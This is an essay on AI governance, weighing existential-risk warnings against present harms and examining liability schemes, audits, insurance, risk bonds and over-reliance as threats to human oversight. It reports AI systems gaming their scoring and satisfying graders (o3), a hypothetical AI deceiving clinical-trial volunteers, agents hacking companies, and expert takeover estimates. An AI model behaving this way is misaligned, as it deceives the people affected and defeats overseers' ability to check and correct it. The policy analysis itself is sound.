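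### Does fear of extinction crowd out other concerns?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction argument on the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Different groups read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing different outcomes and, in some versions, the likelihood and impact of each.

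The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not make people rate AI as less capable of causing immediate harm, and in the first study that rating rose by 0.18 points. Participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second study, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment for the number of hypotheses tested, and it did not reappear in the larger third study.

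Reading a few alarming headlines therefore doesn't seem to make people forget about bias or job losses. But Calo's 2017 argument was mainly about policymakers and research funding, which the experiments did not measure. A survey respondent can rate every danger highly, but legislatures have limited time and funders have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

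Warnings about extinction may be a poor way to get the public's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

Politicians have paid existential risk more attention, though not steadily. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial calling for less talk of AI doomsday, notes that the subject had reached the White House and Downing Street before Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. According to Brookings, policymakers had moved away from it by the 2025 Paris summit. It is plausible but unproven that concern about existential risk distracts governments from present harms. Researchers could test Calo's claim by checking whether spending and legislation on those harms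 fell when interest in extinction peaked and recovered afterwards.

### If the risk is not remote

Calo's argument about opportunity cost also depends on the danger being remote. He wrote in the same 2017 essay that an existential threat, if real, would seem to dwarf every other policy concern. Christiano, however, opened his Toronto lectures by saying he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

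Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes Christiano's definition of a takeover. AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", and a person would be as helpless to stop them as to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon after. He put the risk of a takeover in the next year at about 10 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

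Christiano's reasoning starts from how companies train AI models: they reward high scores, which is different from rewarding help to people, and models are learning to game the scoring. In an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said better graders should help for the next few generations of models. But he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. He also gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government could exist within a year.

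These numbers are one expert's judgment, and there are no past takeovers to check them against. But they don't have to be accurate to weaken Calo's argument, because even a 1 percent chance in the next year would be hard to call remote.

Christiano also doesn't fit the argument about incentives well. He joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, but he wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, which would cost them far more than workshops and white papers. When he joined, he said that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

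Kapoor and colleagues take a position between Calo's and Christiano's. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations can change than on how fast AI improves. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless somebody reforms them. They see alignment as one of many defences, and society's resilience as the most neglected.

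They also see a growing gap between tasks where a computer can easily check success and open-ended work. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Fast progress in mathematics or coding therefore doesn't guarantee the same progress in work that is harder to check. But they plan to repeat the test with newer models, which may soon succeed where the 2026 agents failed.

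Their approach makes it less necessary to choose between addressing present and future harms, because tighter security or better oversight would help with both. However, slow institutional adoption limits some dangers more than others. A hospital can take years to adopt a new system, but an agent can hack into a company that hasn't adopted it.

Calo and Christiano also agree more on policy than their estimates of the risk suggest. In ICDS's *Playing the shell game with technology* (2025), Calo rejects the idea that AI is too complex and fast-moving to regulate, and says that societies don't have to accept technological change as inevitable. Christiano's proposal to slow AI down makes sense only if Calo is right about this.

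## Where liability and human oversight meet AI safety

The programme of We Robot (2023) lists a "Dual Session on Safety" on the first afternoon in Boston, with Thomasen as discussant. Jason Millar and Caitlin Heppner had a paper on an ethical framework for testing safety-critical AI in public, and Kegan Strawn and Daniel Sokol had one on certifiable safety techniques in mobile robots. In both titles, "safety" has roughly its engineering meaning of keeping machines from hurting the people near them.

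The next paper was Claire Boine's "Fiduciary Law to Promote Value Alignment in AI Systems". Fiduciary law requires certain people, such as trustees and lawyers, to put someone else's interests before their own. Clients need this protection partly because they can't check everything a lawyer does, and developers have much the same difficulty with a capable AI system. Boine's title shows that the language of alignment had appeared in the programme by 2023, though one title is weak evidence of wider interest.

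In Berlin in 2026, one panel was titled "AI Safety and assurance: Technological foundations, standards and audits". Assurance means evidence that a system meets its requirements. According to We Robot, Hartzog was the discussant for three papers, on negligence, AI's "latent rulebook" and audits. None of the titles mentions extinction or loss of control. The organisers seem to have put some of the conference's usual subjects under a newer name.

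### Railways and balloons

Veronica Paternolli and Calo asked the Berlin audience whether AI is more like a train or a hot-air balloon. Grossman explains in netwars' *The railway and the balloon* (2026) that nineteenth-century balloons were hard to control, so American law made balloonists strictly liable if they came down in someone's yard. Railways disrupted far more lives but were predictable, and railway companies paid only when they were negligent.

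The paper is subtitled "A Contingent Case for Negligence in Agentic AI", and in Grossman's account the case depends on how companies use AI agents. Companies have spent decades handing customers "shadow work", such as retrieving their own bank statements and proving to websites that they are human. Paternolli and Calo argue that, in exchange for the gentler negligence rule, companies should use agents to take this work back rather than to displace jobs and accumulate wealth.

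This bargain is partly fair because, under negligence, victims bear the loss from accidents that reasonable care would not have prevented, so the public might expect something in return. But Grossman doubts that companies would keep their side of it, since browsers and search engines came with similar promises and now serve the companies that own them. It is also unclear who would enforce the bargain, because a court deciding one injury case would struggle to judge whether an entire industry has reduced people's paperwork.

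The comparison with railways also works only if agents are predictable. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic reported a few months after the Berlin conference are closer to the balloon, so negligence law would have to deal with foreseeability again. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article in the *Journal of Tort Law*, argues that developers shouldn't escape liability merely because the exact chain of events was new or obscure. On this view, if a developer could foresee that its agent might hack somebody, it would not matter that nobody had foreseen how.

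### Auditing more than the model

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026), the panel's paper on audits, draws on the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Investigations found that Boeing had updated the control software without adequate review and that pilots lacked training to counter its errors. The paper treats the crashes as failures of system integration, meaning that parts, people and organisations did not work together properly.

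One review screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on AI audits that looked beyond the model itself. Some audits traced errors from one component to the next, for example from patient records to a diagnostic model. Others examined how a system fitted into a workplace, or what happened when one AI system fed its output to another.

Aviation authorities expect an independent auditor, a recognised standard, and tests of the whole system where the risk comes from the system as a whole. AI audits mostly lacked the first two. Nearly three-quarters were internal, and fewer than 5 percent of the documents referred to an established standard or certification. About two-thirds proposed a method or concept without applying an existing one.

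Only 6.9 percent assessed oversight, which Davis and colleagues define as how clearly someone holds and exercises decision-making authority. In one example, researchers examined whether social workers changed their own risk scores for children when an algorithm produced different ones. An audit like this can show whether a human check required by a company's policy works in practice.

This kind of audit is useful for AI safety, although the review is not about existential risk. A model that seems harmless in a chat window may do damage once a company connects it to email and a payment system, and testing the model alone won't reveal this. However, fewer than 30 percent of the documents covered general-purpose, generative or multimodal AI, and the database searches took place in November 2024, before much of the recent work on agents.

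### Why liability works less well for catastrophes

Suppose a delivery robot has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 million in harm, which is an expected loss of $50,000. A $5,000 precaution that halves the risk saves society $25,000. It saves the manufacturer the same amount, because the manufacturer can afford to pay the damages in full, so a company that wants to save money will take the precaution.

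If the dollar amounts are a million times larger, an AI system has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion in harm, an expected loss of $50 billion. Its developer has only $50 billion in assets, so the developer's expected liability is at most 1 percent of that, or $0.5 billion. A $5 billion precaution that halves the risk would save society an expected $25 billion but save the developer at most $0.25 billion. A developer that considers only its own costs will not take the precaution.

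Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court would award. The threat of those damages doesn't fully deter such a firm. Strict liability does not solve this, because it makes the firm easier to sue without giving it more money. The problem is worse for human extinction, which would leave no court and no one to compensate. Trout (2024) calls this an "extreme judgment-proof problem" in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*.

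The 1 percent is hypothetical, but it isn't high by the standards of the field. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts cited by Oxford Law Blogs (2025), the median respondent put the chance of AI causing an extinction-level event at 5 percent. Such estimates are opinions, and Calo considered the danger far more remote. The arithmetic applies to any harm much larger than a firm's assets, whether or not it threatens humanity.

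Lawsuits also depend on experience with past accidents. Robots and cars cause many small accidents, so courts can compare cases and insurers can estimate future claims, but they have no such record for a type of catastrophe that has never happened.

### Weil's proposal to make firms pay earlier

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who had worked mainly on climate policy, has the best-known proposal for fixing this. He would start with strict liability for harm from frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing these systems to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, which are already subject to strict liability.

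The more unusual part of the proposal applies to cases that courts can hear. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* would use punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, to "pull forward" the cost of catastrophes that nobody could pay for. In one of his examples, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives people into taking part. The developer can afford to compensate the volunteers for the harm they suffer, but the deception also suggests that a similar system might do something much worse. The court would add damages for that larger risk.

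Suppose the $50 billion firm also expects 100 small accidents that are warnings of the catastrophe. The firm's expected payment for the catastrophe covers $0.5 billion of the expected loss, leaving $49.5 billion uncovered. Courts could spread this over the small cases by adding $495 million to each award. If the $5 billion precaution halved both the number of small accidents and the risk of catastrophe, it would now save the firm about $25 billion, so the firm would take it.

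The scheme works only if there are enough warnings. If the firm had just a one-in-ten chance of a single small accident, a court would have to add $495 billion to the award, and the firm could not pay that either. An AI system that behaved well until it could do enormous harm might give no warning.

Firms could also prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings without making the catastrophe less likely. In the example, a filter that stopped all 100 of them would save the firm $49.5 billion in punitive damages even if the larger risk stayed the same. In the discussion under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agreed that this could happen and answered that the formula should give heavy weight to how closely the two risks are correlated. Damages would be high if the steps that prevent a small harm usually reduce the catastrophic risk too, and low otherwise.

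This is sensible in principle but hard to apply. A judge would need to know how a fault in a clinical trial relates to a disaster that has never happened, and experts disagree greatly about how likely such a disaster is. If the court in the example put the risk at 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the extra damages in each case would fall from $495 million to $49.5 million.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung accept that liability has a role, but think it should mostly fill gaps until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers create risks for other people. An advantage of liability is that the firm, which knows its own system best, can look for the cheapest precaution, whereas a regulator would have to know about the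 precaution before ordering it.

### Who would insure the risk?

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), the announcement of a talk he gave there, says the required amount would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. Insurance would make more money available for victims and could reward safer firms with lower premiums. But the amount of cover needed for lower premiums to pay for the precaution in the worked example is huge. The precaution costs $5 billion and halves the risk. If an insurer charged only for the expected loss, it would have to provide $1 trillion in cover for the premium to fall by $5 billion.

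Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers would price AI coverage in ways that make firms safer. A reply published by LawAI, a legal research institute, is more hopeful but agrees that many things would have to go right. Schwarcz and Wolff seem to have the better argument about catastrophes, where insurers have no past claims to help them learn which precautions work.

Trout proposes that the government take on the risk and charge developers for it in advance. The fee would depend on surveys of experts, including the developers, with a scoring method that rewards honest answers. In the example, a fee equal to the full expected loss would fall from $50 billion to $25 billion if the firm took the precaution, which gives the firm a reason to act before anything goes wrong. However, the fee's accuracy depends on the experts' guesses.

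Oxford Law Blogs describes another scheme, "shared residual liability", under which AI firms would cover damages that one of them could not pay. It is modelled on the associations through which American insurers cover the claims of failed insurers. AI firms would then have a reason to object if another firm was careless. But ten firms with $50 billion each could pay only a tenth of a $5 trillion loss.

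At We Robot 2026, a paper presented in the accountability panel, not the AI safety panel, proposed raising money from investors to compensate victims of AI harm. The published version, *AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026), adapts the catastrophe bonds that insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into an escrow account. If the AI system causes a bad outcome that the bond defines in advance, the money goes to the victims. Otherwise, investors get it back with a return.

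Developers of riskier systems have to offer investors a higher return on the bond. If a safe investment pays 4 percent and investors see a 1 percent chance of losing everything, they need about 5 percent from the bond to match the safe investment on average. At a 5 percent chance, they need about 9.5 percent. The paper's model also assumes that investors dislike risk, so they would ask for more than this. In the model, developers can raise money more cheaply if they make good outcomes more likely. Disclosing more about the system usually helps too, because investors then worry less about extreme results.

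A weakness of the proposal is that developers define the bad outcome themselves. Papyshev and colleagues expect the market to punish narrow or vague definitions, but investors lose money only when the defined event happens. In the paper's own model, a definition that is harder to meet makes the bond safer for investors, so they would accept a lower return. The victims' protection therefore depends on auditors marking down bad definitions, and Davis and colleagues found that independent auditors are scarce.

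Papyshev and colleagues set aside existential risk to concentrate on current systems. But one of their main examples of "rogue behavior" is specification gaming, a standard problem in alignment research in which a system follows the letter of its instructions but defeats their purpose. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes similar bonds for extreme risks, so people with different concerns have proposed similar financial tools. Both versions have a problem of scale, because a bond can pay victims only as much as investors put in.

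### When liability weakens human oversight

Liability can also make a system harder to supervise. Froomkin, Kerr and the computer scientist Joelle Pineau argue in "When AIs Outperform Doctors" that malpractice law, which is negligence law for professionals, could push doctors out of diagnosis once machines do it better. In the subtitle, they call this "a tort-induced over-reliance on machine learning". The paper is a chapter of the second *Robot Law* book, edited by Calo and colleagues.

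If a machine gets 50 of every 1,000 diagnoses wrong, a doctor gets 100 wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated, the doctor will be right in 45 of the 50 cases where the machine is wrong. That makes it very useful to have both, but they will disagree in 140 cases, and the machine will be right in 95 of them. A doctor who overrules the machine will usually be wrong, and will then have to explain to a court why they ignored the more accurate opinion.

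Deferring to the machine is the safest choice for an individual doctor. Hospitals then have little reason to pay doctors for a second opinion that almost never changes anything, and doctors who rarely diagnose patients lose the skill or never learn it. When most medical records contain the machine's diagnoses, researchers also have fewer independent human judgments to test it or train its successor. Each decision to defer may be reasonable, but together these decisions remove the means of detecting the machine's errors.

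Losing the doctor's check would not necessarily harm patients. The machine might be so accurate that the check matters little, and biopsies or later symptoms can reveal some mistakes without a doctor's opinion. The argument is strongest where the correct diagnosis takes years to become clear or where a new disease changes the data the machine receives.

People who work on AI safety have a similar fear about oversight in general. As AI systems do more of the work, the people nominally in charge may approve results they can no longer judge. Alignment researchers also worry about systems that, unlike the diagnostic machine, learn to satisfy whoever is checking them, as versions of OpenAI's o3 did in the experiments with invented graders. A skilled doctor can catch an ordinary mistake more easily than one made by a system that has learned what doctors look for.

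Requiring a human to sign off on each decision would not solve either problem if that person lacked the skill, time or information to disagree. It might just create another moral crumple zone, with the doctor taking the blame for the machine's mistakes. A better rule would protect doctors' ability to check the machine, for example by having them diagnose a sample of patients before seeing its answer. This would cost money and somewhat reduce accuracy in the short term, so hospitals worried about lawsuits probably won't do it unless the law gives them some protection.

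### The SAFE AI Act

American legislators have wavered on liability. California's S.B. 53 limits penalties to $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, according to LawAI. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, said his earlier bill was more about liability and this one was more about transparency.

Members of Congress returned to the question of liability in autumn 2026. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A week later, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

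The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act combines liability with direct regulation. Its sponsors are the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy. They released an outline on 19 November 2026 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The text followed on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

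*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the liability clause would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The clause bears on Calo and Balkin's problem of harm that nobody intended. It would help the victim of a hack by an AI agent much more than the victims of a $5 trillion catastrophe, because a clear right to sue doesn't increase the amount a developer can pay.

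For larger dangers, the draft would let the government act beforehand. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before their release or internal use, and the Commerce Secretary could block a dangerous one. The Commerce Department's AI standards centre could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research. The medical example suggests that such a rule should measure whether people can still find errors, not just how many people sign off.

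As of 4 December 2026, the SAFE AI Act was a discussion draft, and its sponsors had been asking experts for comments. If Congress passed it in its present form, most of its measures would start after 18 months, but the power to order an emergency halt would start almost immediately.

The draft borrows from both of the approaches below, which differ mainly in emphasis.

| | Liability and accountability | Alignment and existential risk |
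|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Who must pay or answer when a system causes harm? | Will the system do what people intend, and can they stop it if it doesn't? |
| Evidence used | Accidents, court cases and audits of systems in use | Experiments on models, incidents with agents and expert estimates of future risk |
| Remedy before harm | Standards, audits, insurance and the threat of a lawsuit | Better training, testing before release, limits on capabilities and human oversight |
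| Remedy after harm | Compensation and punitive damages | Halting or retraining the model, if people still can |
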